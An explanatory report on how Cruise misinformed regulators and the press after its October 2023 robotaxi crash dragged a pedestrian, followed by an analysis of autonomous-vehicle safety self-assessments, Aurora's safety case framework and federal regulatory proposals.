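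NHTSA asked whether Cruise's remote staff and the car's sensors could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Wood said both could. But Exponent found that the software never classified or tracked her legs, so his answer could have led NHTSA to believe that the software had recognised a trapped person. Participants also recalled that either Wood or a regulator said the worst thing to do would be to move the car with someone under it. The remark was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had done this. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

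The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the crash video Cruise showed in their meeting. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the later movement from another government agency. Several Cruise employees recalled Wood playing the full video, with interruptions, while one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that he had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that connection problems may well have kept the DMV from seeing the end.

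The later meeting with the city agencies suggests that the DMV's officials did not see the dragging, whichever video Wood played. He showed the city officials the full video without any connection problems, and they soon asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Two Cruise employees watching for the first time were startled to see the car move again. In the earlier meeting, eight officials from the DMV and the Highway Patrol were watching remotely. It is unlikely that all of them missed something so obvious, though some of Cruise's staff suggested that the DMV's officials had looked away in shock.

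The CPUC received only a phone call. Cruise's representative followed approved talking points that left out everything after the first impact. He said he offered to show the video and that the CPUC's analyst declined. The analyst stated under oath that he made no such offer. Two internal messages from October support his account, but both came from Cruise's staff and neither was written on the day of the call. Cruise sent the CPUC the video on 19 October, the deadline for a formal request. The written summary sent with it mentioned the pullover but not the dragging.

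Cruise's staff realised that day that the regulators had missed the most important fact, which was that the car had moved after running over the pedestrian. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the report, reproduces messages that Fenrick exchanged with a colleague after the DMV meeting. Her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". Yet nobody called NHTSA or the DMV to explain that the car had moved.

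On 10 October, the DMV had to ask for a copy of the video. Three days later, Cruise showed it a different, nine-minute recording that left out footage from the low front cameras with the clearest view of the impact and the pullover. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

### What Cruise told the press

Cruise gave reporters a false account for most of the day. It shared its screen to show news organisations a 21-second video, made on the night of the crash, that ended before the dragging. Its staff also told reporters, on condition that no one be named as the source, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The people who wrote this statement did not yet know it was misleading.

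By the end of the 6:45 a.m. meeting, Cruise's senior leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. They decided not to change the company's public statement, partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Staff continued to show the short video and repeat the sentence into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. On 6 October, Forbes reported the dragging, citing a San Francisco politician. Cruise had declined to comment. Its head of communications thought the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

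Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considers Cruise's statements to reporters the worst part of its conduct. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, he argues that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. The evidence of intent is stronger here than for the meetings with regulators, because a failed internet connection cannot explain why staff repeated a statement that their leaders knew was wrong. The communications chief's distinction is also largely irrelevant, since a company may be free not to talk to reporters, but Cruise had already given them an account of the crash.

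### The written reports to NHTSA

Federal rules required Cruise to send NHTSA a written report within a day and an update after ten days, both describing events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave most of this work to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. Fenrick and the communications director approved the first report. Editors changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding what the car did next. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA the video.

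For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident and, in particular, the woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked the incident database and reported no updates. No lawyer reviewed the report, which NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates to 11 October, five days after Forbes had published the missing fact.

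GM then urged Cruise to be more thorough, and Bleich told his staff to include the dragging in the next report. One company lawyer thought this was unnecessary because the upcoming recall notice would cover it. Cruise filed the report on 3 November, a month after the crash. It was the first Cruise report under the federal order to state that the car had pulled the woman forward.

Some employees said they thought NHTSA only wanted to know about the collision itself. This is hard to reconcile with the form, which asks for "post-crash details". In late October, a Cruise lawyer drafted an explanation for employees, which the company did not use. The draft also said Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video before filing the first report, but on the day of the meeting the same lawyer had written that the video cut out before the car started moving again.

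### Mistakes or deception?

Bleich first suggested an outside review on the day of the suspension. He warned in a message, which Luu reproduces, that people would not take the word of Cruise's employees over the DMV's. Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel the next day.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to NHTSA while trying to hide the same facts from the DMV. It also noted that Cruise had discussed the dragging openly with the city agencies, which could have told the other regulators.

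This is good evidence that Cruise's staff did not go into the meetings planning to deceive regulators, but much weaker evidence about what they intended afterwards, when at least some of them knew that the regulators had not understood. Two interviewees had heard that a participant in the DMV meeting was relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging. One recalled hearing that the person had said "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief does not prove that anyone had intended to deceive. That is true, but staying silent after noticing a misunderstanding is a separate decision from giving a poor presentation.

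The review also had gaps. Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff before the firm finished its review, and some of the people who had been at the scene or had monitored the car remotely then declined interviews or did not respond. The firm did not assess the safety of the cars or Cruise's safety processes. Smith criticises it for quoting Cruise's internal discussions at length while revealing almost nothing about GM's, even though GM was also its client and had pressed for the fuller report to NHTSA. He also objects to the firm's talk of "restoring" trust, because being trusted is different from being trustworthy and, in his view, Cruise had to earn trust for the first time.

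Luu thinks Cruise looks both better and worse in the report than in the press coverage. He thinks the conduct the report condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. That may explain why so many people at Cruise thought playing a video was enough. Industry norms are a poor defence for a company whose products can kill people, and Luu contrasts the industry's habits with the culture of safety-critical engineering.

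Ten months after the review, Cruise accepted a less favourable conclusion by admitting that it had provided a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation" of the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announces a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company meets their conditions. The charge concerned the written reports, not the meetings.

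The announcement and the law firm's report give almost the same facts, including the failed video and the copy that Cruise sent to NHTSA that afternoon. They differ mainly on intent. No court tested the announcement's conclusion, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. "Influence" also covers more than hiding a fact altogether, and Cruise could hardly have expected to do that once NHTSA had the video. But Cruise formally accepted responsibility, so the law firm's finding that the evidence did not establish intent is no longer the complete answer.

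### The suspension, and why disclosure matters to safety

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and for driverless testing, but still allowed testing with a safety driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds:

- The performance of the cars showed that they were not safe for public operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
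- Its acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Its testing practices required immediate suspension for the safety of people on the road.

Quinn Emanuel's explanation of the suspension quotes only the last two, which apply to the testing permit. It leaves out the DMV's finding of misrepresentation, the most serious accusation against Cruise's staff and the most relevant to the firm's review.

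The DMV wrote that Cruise's omission hindered its ability to evaluate whether the cars were operating safely. On 3 October, the DMV's director was at Cruise's offices for a meeting, arranged before the crash, about expanding the fleet in San Francisco. If he had relied on what Cruise's staff told him, he would have believed that a human driver threw a woman in front of a Cruise car, which then braked and stopped, and the crash would have seemed like bad luck. But the car then dragged her, which revealed a fault in software that Cruise used across its driverless fleet. That was a reason not to add more cars until engineers had fixed it.

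Disclosure is therefore part of the safety argument. Regulators see very little of a fleet's driving directly, so the claim that the cars are safe depends on the operator reporting its failures. Suppose a fleet has driven far enough that regulators would expect three serious failures if the cars were unsafe. If failures occur independently and the operator reports each one with probability *r*, the chance that regulators hear of none is e^(−3*r*). With full reporting, this is about 5%, so a clean record is strong evidence against that failure rate. If the operator reports only one failure in five, the chance is about 55%, so a clean record is only weak evidence.

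The value of *r* depends on the company's lawyers, managers and procedures rather than on its cars, so more driving can't make up for not knowing it. One known omission also makes the company's other reports less credible. When Cruise reviewed its past crash reports for NHTSA, it found four more that needed further detail about what the automated driving system had done. All four were low-speed crashes without severe injuries, but minor crashes can reveal a fault before it seriously hurts someone. A former autonomous-vehicle executive told Luu that companies become terrible at handling incidents if they can cover up the small ones until a big one happens.

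### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

| Date | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspended the driverless permits | None |
| November 2023 | Vogt resigned | None |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announced that it would cut 24% of its workforce | None |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC approved a settlement | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA issued its consent order | $1.5 million |
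| 14 November 2024 | Cruise entered the deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |
| 10 December 2024 | GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business | None |

Within days of the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city. By January 2024, 11 employees directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators had left the company.

The CPUC ordered Cruise in December 2023 to show why it should not be penalised for withholding information and for misleading public comments. The second charge concerned a blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Cruise later removed the post, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. Cruise offered $75,000 and asked for mediation. CPUC (2024) refused mediation because Cruise was the only party to that part of the case and would have been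 "negotiating against and with itself".

Cruise eventually agreed to pay the maximum fine, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). It also promised to give California regulators more data on collisions, according to Chiem's *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (2024). San Francisco's transport agency had wanted an independent investigation. The CPUC declined and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report instead, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). The CPUC therefore settled a dispute about what Cruise had told CPUC staff by using a review that Cruise had paid for and that included no interviews with those staff.

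The federal agreements required regular reporting as well as payments. For two years, Cruise had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its operations, major software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Its three-year agreement with prosecutors required a safety compliance programme with annual reports. The reasons prosecutors gave for leniency included Cruise's cooperation, its decision to publish the internal investigation and the departure of the employees it held responsible.

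The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. SFist reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, and Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* describes a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM. The suspension probably cost Cruise far more than the penalties, because it stopped the driverless service the company was trying to expand.

When GM withdrew its funding, it cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition among robotaxi companies. It planned to use Cruise's technology and staff for driver assistance in its own cars. GM did not cite the crash or the penalties, so how much they contributed is uncertain. But by then Cruise had gone more than 13 months without its driverless permits in California, and it never got them back.

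## Did the companies' published safety reports match what they did?

The companies' safety reports were mostly too general to check against what they did. Uber published no report until after the Tempe crash, and much of it described plans. GM, Cruise's owner, published a report in 2018, and Cruise published its own in 2022. The San Francisco crash does not prove that either report contained a false statement, but GM's account of what its car would do after a crash left out the danger to anyone the car had hit. Cruise made its clearest false statements after the crash, to reporters and to NHTSA.

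### What a self-assessment contains

In its first policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016, NHTSA planned to ask developers for reports on their own safety. According to the NTSB, NHTSA expected these reports to be voluntary but might later require them. In its second policy, in September 2017, NHTSA invited Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments (VSSAs) on 12 subjects: system safety, the operational design domain (ODD), detecting and responding to objects and events, fallback to a minimal risk condition (MRC), validation methods, the human-machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and training, and compliance with federal, state and local laws.

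None of the 12 topics in the guidance covered how a company manages safety, although the NTSB traced Uber's part in the Tempe crash to its safety culture. The guidance also gave little detail on how to achieve its goals. For example, it only encouraged developers "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers' attention.

Waymo (2017) published its first safety report a month after the guidance appeared. By November 2019, 16 developers had submitted self-assessments to NHTSA, while 62 had permits to test in California with a person in the car. The two groups may not overlap completely, but most developers had clearly not published one. The NTSB found that the reports varied considerably in subjects and detail. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said that some had a good amount of detail while others "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars'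 *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

Even so, regulators sometimes used the reports. Pennsylvania let developers applying for a test permit submit a self-assessment in place of the state's own risk plan, and two did so. The state asked all six applicants for more information before it granted any permits.

### Uber's report and its earlier practice

Uber published *A Principled Approach to Safety* on 2 November 2018, seven weeks before it resumed testing on public roads. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018) compares it with the five self-assessments other companies had already released. Uber's was the only one that discussed at any length how to measure safety. Unlike the other companies, Uber also released an outside review of its safety culture, by the law firm LeClairRyan.

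Uber wrote in its safety report that showing its cars were safer than human drivers would require "tractable, credible metrics", but it cited examples from a study it had commissioned from the RAND Corporation instead of proposing its own. The other companies' reports had even less on how to measure safety. Nuro, which makes delivery robots, wrote that it measured success by how many people's lives its products substantially improved, but did not explain how it would count them.

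Uber's report also gave little detail about its software. Its diagram of the development process centred on fixing bugs found in testing, and had no steps for setting requirements or designing the software. The only methods the report gave for showing that the software reliably recognised its surroundings were road tests and some simulation. This was a serious gap, because extensive road testing had not led Uber to correct its faulty prediction rules before the Tempe crash.

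Uber was open about some of its unfinished work. It wrote that it was working on a safety case, and in June 2019 *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019), a presentation for Uber, described the safety case as still under development.

The report was strongest on test operators, with detailed sections on their duties and training. Uber had treated operators differently before the crash, which doesn't make these claims false but does show how little such claims can prove. If Uber had published a self-assessment in early 2018, it could have truthfully written that it banned phones at the wheel, required drug tests, trained operators for at least three weeks and checked video from inside the cars.

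The NTSB found that these policies looked much better on paper than in practice:

- Vasquez had never taken a drug test for Uber, even after the crash, when its policy required one.
- Managers usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation.
- Between April 2017 and February 2018, those checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

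Uber should have concluded from the 18 cases that its ban was not enough, especially as it checked so few videos. A self-assessment that mentioned only the ban would have been accurate but misleading, because readers would also have needed to know how often managers checked and what they found.

After the crash, Uber gave the NTSB records showing that it was now carrying out its drug tests. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when an operator looked away for several seconds. These changes make Uber's later claims about operators more credible, but the NTSB was examining the company because someone had died, and readers of other developers' reports had no comparable investigation to check them against.

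### What General Motors and Cruise claimed

In its 2018 report, General Motors described a planned Cruise car with no steering wheel or pedals, and wrote that its development work and planned service "fully" addressed all 12 of NHTSA's subjects. Cruise published its own safety report in November 2022. *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* (Wessling, 2022) summarised the report's main claims. Cruise also discussed transparency and trust in its impact report for 2022.

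The table compares claims from all these reports with what investigators found. The findings about GM's and Cruise's claims come mainly from investigations of the 2023 crash.

| Published claim | What investigators found | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018: test operators would have clear duties and thorough training | Uber had rarely checked on operators before the crash; the NTSB later documented new training and monitoring | A plan that Uber largely carried out |
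| GM, 2018: after a crash, the car would "typically" brake to a controlled stop and enter a safe state | The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman about 20 feet | Vague, and omits the danger to a person the car has hit |
| GM, 2018: the car could brake fully if a person suddenly entered its lane | It commanded braking 0.53 seconds after she landed and slowed by 0.5 mph before contact | Probably true, but omits reaction time |
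| GM, 2018: after a malfunction, the car would slow down or pull over and stop safely, "as appropriate" | The pullover after the collision caused the dragging | Vague, and omits the danger of pulling over |
| GM, 2018: sensors would alert remote staff after a crash, and they would check on passengers | Staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving | Broadly accurate, but omits whether the car would wait for them |
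| GM, 2018: its analysis established that the car would handle unpredictable situations safely | The software never considered whether the Nissan might hit the woman | A goal written as an achievement |
| Cruise, 2022: its safety management system encouraged a culture of safety | Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and weak coordination, but did not assess the safety processes | Doubtful, but not disproved |
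| Cruise, 2022: it offered the public transparency and a service they could trust | Staff kept giving reporters an account that senior leaders knew was wrong | Contradicted by its later conduct |

GM's report was about five years old by the time of the crash, and GM had planned to keep updating the cars' software, so a description that was accurate in 2018 might not have applied to the car in San Francisco. Despite the mismatches, the report may have been accurate when GM published it, but an old self-assessment is a poor guide to a current car. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, updated its own report regularly, and Aurora (2022) was the third edition.

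### How an accurate report can mislead

GM wrote that if a person suddenly entered the lane, the car "can apply the full braking capability of the vehicle brake system". That was probably true, but strong brakes help only if the software uses them in time, and GM gave no figure for how quickly the software would react.

GM's account of prediction has a similar problem. GM wrote that its software often had to predict how other road users would respond to each other, for example that a turning car would yield to a pedestrian in a crosswalk. That prediction does not prepare the software for a driver who fails to yield. A reader could easily have assumed that the software also checked whether two other road users might collide, but Cruise's software did not do this in 2023.

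Some of the omissions in GM's report came from its focus on passengers. The section on behaviour after a crash covers unlocking the doors, disconnecting the battery and calling help for passengers who do not respond. These precautions are sensible, but in the 2023 San Francisco crash the Cruise car was empty and the injured person was underneath it. NHTSA had put behaviour after a crash on its list, but GM could address the required subject without mentioning the danger to a person under the car.

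The claims about analysis and testing are harder to defend. According to GM, its process established that the car's computer "will safely handle the unpredictable circumstances that it will face on public roads". Elsewhere in the report, GM said it was still collecting the millions of miles of data that it hoped would show the car was a safe driver. GM also described one method of analysis as a way of "identifying all possible hazards in a design". This is probably the closest it came to a false statement, because no method can guarantee that engineers have identified every hazard.

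GM reported that its test cars encountered emergency vehicles 270 times per 1,000 miles in San Francisco, compared with six times in the Phoenix suburbs. This supports GM's claim that San Francisco was a demanding place to test, but GM did not report how often the cars responded correctly.

Cruise's 2022 record also depended on an undefined term. Wessling reported that its cars had driven 500,000 driverless miles "without any major incidents". In September 2022, two months before that article, San Francisco had complained to NHTSA about Cruise cars failing in traffic lanes. City and County of San Francisco (2023) said that in most of the early incidents, Cruise had to send staff to retrieve the car. Whether these incidents were "major" depends on whether the word covers blocked roads or only serious crashes.

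A more useful report would make claims that could turn out to be wrong. For example, a developer could write that its car stays still after hitting a person, report how often it moved too early in tests, and publish a correction if a software update changed the result. A careless company could copy most of GM's general statements, but it would struggle to produce good test results if its car drove off with a person underneath.

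### Were the reports meant to prove safety?

NHTSA wanted the reports to show the public that developers were "considering the safety aspects" of their systems, and to encourage shared industry practices and public trust. Given those modest aims, it is unfair to criticise a self-assessment for not being a complete safety case. Even a general report records what a company promised, which made the comparison above possible.

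Informing the public and building its trust are different goals. A report that cannot show whether a car is safe gives readers little reason to trust the car. Writing for the public is a better excuse for leaving out test results than for presenting goals as achievements, because readers who can't see the company's evidence are the least able to tell a goal from an achievement.

On 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent NHTSA its two recommendations on the companies' safety self-assessments. It asked NHTSA to make these reports compulsory for companies testing, or planning to test, unfinished systems on public roads (H-19-47). It also asked NHTSA to evaluate the reports continually and decide whether each company had adequate safeguards, including ways to monitor its operators' attention (H-19-48).

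NHTSA (2020) declined the following March in a letter. It wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers about how to evaluate the information, and that voluntary reports were the best and quickest way to promote transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

NHTSA had a point about the lack of consensus. The NTSB itself accepted that it would be difficult to develop a standard measure of how well a car detects and classifies objects. But an official could have found several of Uber's weaknesses without such a measure, for example by asking how often managers checked the cabin videos and requesting the records. NHTSA could have started with questions like these while engineers worked on the harder measurements.

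Many NTSB recommendations are refused because of cost, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*. Federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of safety regulations, but the NTSB doesn't have to do this for its recommendations. NHTSA's letter, however, did not mention cost.

The NTSB (2021) again asked for a requirement that developers provide safety information and that someone evaluate it. More than six years after the two original recommendations, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated on 21 April 2026, still listed both as "Open – Unacceptable Response". A related recommendation, to check how developers' self-assessments deal with school buses, has the same status.

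The NTSB now considers the reports to have "very limited benefit". Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says many of them lack meaningful technical information because they are voluntary and NHTSA does not evaluate them. The lack of evaluation is probably the bigger problem, because if NHTSA required the reports but nobody checked them, more companies might just publish marketing material.

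### What developers publish now, and what Congress has proposed

Besides self-assessments, some developers now publish safety case frameworks or compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Uber no longer develops its own self-driving cars but works with companies that do. In April 2026, Uber (2026) published safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles on its platform.

Federal proposals have moved towards safety cases. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. Participants would need an independent assessment of their safety case, which self-assessments do not require. Auto Innovators (2025), an industry group, asked NHTSA to clarify who could serve as an independent assessor and what evidence would be enough. These are reasonable questions, and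 they show that the lack of consensus NHTSA described in 2020 remained.

Representative Bob Latta introduced *H. R. 7390*, known as the SELF DRIVE Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 February 2026. The bill would require manufacturers to develop a safety case for vehicles with automated driving systems and make it available to regulators, according to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley.

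Requiring a safety case would improve significantly on a voluntary report, because a safety case has to connect each claim to evidence. But Smart Cities Dive reported that a draft discussed by a House committee in January would have let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating vehicles with a safety case on file, with a possible exception for rules that already applied to vehicles in use. A manufacturer could therefore have reduced state oversight by filing a weak safety case that no federal official had approved.

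In testimony on the draft, Brooks (2026) objected that it would let companies put vehicles into commercial use without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities" and warned that it required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. Less reporting would make the safety cases harder to check, since crash reports are one of the few ways a regulator can discover that a company's cars do not behave as the company claims.

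A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, the last action that Congress Docket (2026) lists. A separate House proposal would create federal rules for autonomous commercial vehicles that operate between states, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). As of April 2026, the NTSB still found no federal requirement for companies to manage safety risks when testing automated driving systems on public roads.

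## What do the published safety case frameworks contain, and what would they have caught?

Uber published a safety case framework sixteen months after the Tempe crash, and Aurora developed it further after buying Uber's self-driving unit. If Uber had needed evidence for every claim in Aurora's version before testing, it would have had to confront its weak supervision of operators, and probably its one-second braking delay. The framework's claims about what a car does after a collision are very general, so it would have helped Cruise much less.

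### From Uber to Aurora

Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, released its framework on 16 July 2019. Quartz, a business news site, described it as the industry's first and reported that anyone could copy or modify it. Its top claim was that Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and its subclaims covered hardware, software, testing, simulation and staff training. Noah Zych, ATG's chief of staff, called the framework "imperfect" and said it would take time to finish.

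Uber had already settled on five principles, which Kenner presented in June 2019. Aurora kept them when it published its own version in August 2021, for trucks as well as cars. Aurora turns each principle into a claim:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and resolves every safety problem it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk.
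- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in cases of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, which include collisions and cyberattacks.
- **Trustworthy:** the company itself deserves trust.

The last principle covers safety culture, communication with the public and independent review. This improves on NHTSA's 12 topics for self-assessments, which left out how a company manages safety. Aurora reasons that its claims about the vehicle are more likely to be accurate if the company is well run and outsiders can verify what it tells them. Cruise's conduct after the San Francisco crash supports this.

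The Chinese electronics journal 电子技术应用 reprinted the 2021 framework in English and Chinese as *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021). The framework contains about 270 claims, roughly two-thirds of them under "proficient". Twenty-two are about test operators, and nine are about harm during and after a collision.

### One branch of the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree. Rectangles contain the claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain why a claim divides into the smaller claims below it. Circles at the bottom refer to the evidence, and rounded boxes give the context in which a claim applies. A small diamond under a goal means the argument for it is still undeveloped. Aurora combines GSN with ordinary prose, according to Lieu (2021).

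One branch of Aurora's framework, in slightly simplified wording, runs like this:

1. Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
2. The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
3. The company operates the vehicle in the way it planned.
4. During testing, vehicle operators reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
5. The operator is alert and pays attention to the road.
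6. A monitoring system alerts the operator to inattention.

The public version of the branch ends there. A complete branch would need two types of evidence, which Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) calls product and process evidence. Product evidence could include tests of how often the monitoring camera misses an operator who is looking down, how soon the alert sounds and how quickly operators respond. Process evidence would show that staff ran those tests carefully and that someone independent reviewed them.

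The Tempe crash shows why the timing of an alert matters. Rafaela Vasquez's last look down began 6 seconds before impact, and she had taken 3 seconds to respond to an earlier alert. If a monitoring system had alerted her after she had looked away for 2 seconds, and she had again taken 3 seconds to respond, she would have had 1 second left. The car would have traveled a little over 60 feet in that time, but it needed about 70 feet to stop. An alert half a second earlier would have given her enough room.

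The sixth claim would be true of both systems, but only the faster one would have prevented the crash. The slower one might still have helped, because Vasquez had looked down 23 times in about three minutes, and repeated alerts could have broken the habit before she reached Elaine Herzberg.

A strategy box between the fifth and sixth claims would have to explain why an alert is enough to keep an operator attentive. In Tempe, whether an alert was enough depended on the car's speed, its stopping distance and the operator's reaction time. Without that explanation, a reader can see that Aurora considers monitoring relevant, but not whether the monitoring is good enough.

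### Testing the framework on the two crashes

The table matches four failures with the closest claims in Aurora's 2021 framework.

| What went wrong | Closest claims | Would they have forced the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez looked away for long periods and nothing alerted her | The operator is attentive; a monitoring system alerts the operator to inattention | Yes |
| Uber replaced two operators with one | The operator has an appropriate set of responsibilities | Only if a reviewer raised it |
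| Uber's software waited one second before it could brake in an emergency | The system's timings are acceptable; analysis justifies the thresholds in all safety requirements | Probably |
| The Cruise car drove on after hitting the woman | The car detects a collision; it functions appropriately during and after one | No |

Uber could not have supported the monitoring claim in March 2018, because its cars had no system for alerting an inattentive operator. It could more easily have defended its change from two operators to one. None of the 22 claims about operators specifies how many people should be in the car, and Uber could have argued, as it did at the time, that its new tablet made the job manageable for one person.

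It would have been hard to leave the braking delay out of an honest account of the system's timing. But Uber could have treated the delay as a way to reduce false alarms rather than as a safety requirement, and then it would not have had to justify the delay's length under the claim about thresholds. Uber would have had a harder time supporting the claim that the system's notifications are effective, because the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

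Aurora's framework also includes a claim that the vehicle's own safety features reduce harm in a collision. The claim probably refers mainly to equipment such as airbags, but a good reviewer might still have used it to ask why Uber had switched off City Safety, Volvo's emergency braking system.

In the Cruise crash, the claim about detecting a collision was true, even though the software identified the wrong point of impact. Whether the car then "functioned appropriately" depends on what the developer considers appropriate, and Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions. Aurora's claim that a minimal risk manoeuvre is "reasonably low in risk" is more relevant, but it applies to manoeuvres that respond to a fault, and the Cruise car had no fault when it began to pull over.

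The other claims about collisions concern the vehicle's safety features and whether staff, emergency services and passengers can respond, but none mentions a person the car has hit. A separate claim, that the developer has thoroughly identified the hazards of operating its vehicles, would cover someone trapped under the car only if an engineer had already thought of that hazard.

Uber and Aurora wrote their frameworks after the Tempe crash, when any developer would have known to include operators' attention. Including it is therefore weak evidence that the frameworks can reveal unfamiliar problems. The Cruise crash is a fairer test because Aurora had published its claims two years earlier, and those claims did much worse on it. Aurora may have addressed the danger behind that crash in its unpublished claims, but the published ones do not show this.

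### Why the claims are so general

Aurora deliberately made its claims general. Beuse and Lieu (2023) explain in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* that the framework sets out what the argument must achieve and leaves Aurora's engineers to decide how. One example they give is the claim that Aurora reviews the industry's prevailing standards and documents how it follows them. The claim names no particular standard, so Aurora can replace an outdated one without rewriting its argument. Nat Beuse had been Uber's head of safety when Uber released the original framework.

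This flexibility makes sense for standards, which change every few years, and for a framework that has to cover both highway trucks and city cars. But a general claim about behaviour after a collision loses precision for little benefit. A specific one, such as "The vehicle stays still until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or against it", would apply to almost any vehicle, and an engineer could test it.

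When Uber released its framework, engineers on the System Safety Mailing List raised similar concerns. Thomas (2019) complained that Uber had avoided the hardest questions, such as "how safe is safe enough?" and what evidence would prove it. He also asked why Uber wanted to reinvent the work instead of starting from the methods of companies like Airbus, Siemens and Boeing. He warned that Uber would "have to repeat decades of work and failures" unless it built on what other safety engineers had done.

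The first complaint still applies to Aurora's version, since a developer can define "acceptably safe" however it likes. The framework includes a claim that potentially harmful events are less frequent than a target, but the published text gives no target. Thomas's second complaint was harsher than Uber deserved, because safety cases came from other industries and Uber told Quartz that some of its material could be found in a typical airline manual. Still, a developer can copy the structure of a safety case much more easily than it can gain the experience needed to fill it in well.

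In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, part of the same discussion, Grazebrook (2019) asked whether the framework failed completely to address the human in the loop. He worked at Airbus but was writing in a personal capacity. He wanted evidence that a normal person could do whatever the system required of them. It is striking that he had to ask Uber this after the Tempe crash. Aurora's 22 claims about operators cover much of this, but they deal more with whether operators are suitable, trained and attentive than with whether anyone can supervise the car well for hours.

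Bruce Hunter had already replied to Thomas that, in fairness to Uber, it had published only a summary of the first layers of its safety case. He was glad Uber had made this public, but thought it lacked the strategy and context that should support the claims. He also thought it a shame that Uber had not completed the safety case before starting its trials, and said "you wouldn't get away with it in other industries."

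Michael Jackson argued that a framework like Uber's meant little without an explicit description of the environment in which the cars would work. Apollo 11's designers could not control space, he wrote, but they knew enough about the part their spacecraft would cross. If Uber had written such a description for Tempe, including its assumption that pedestrians would cross at crosswalks, anyone who had driven along Mill Avenue could have told the company that the assumption was false.

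Martin (2019), who worked on safety certification at an engineering company, was more positive. He wrote that Uber, without a regulator forcing it to, had challenged its competitors to be equally open and structured. In his view, other developers had published only marketing material about safety. He had a point, since the critics could identify specific gaps in Uber's argument only because Uber had published it.

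### The standard UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, including self-driving cars. It first appeared in 2020, the year after Uber's framework. Older standards dealt mainly with hardware and software failures and functional insufficiencies, such as Uber's faulty prediction rules. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a 2026 engineering paper, argues that these standards are not enough for self-driving cars.

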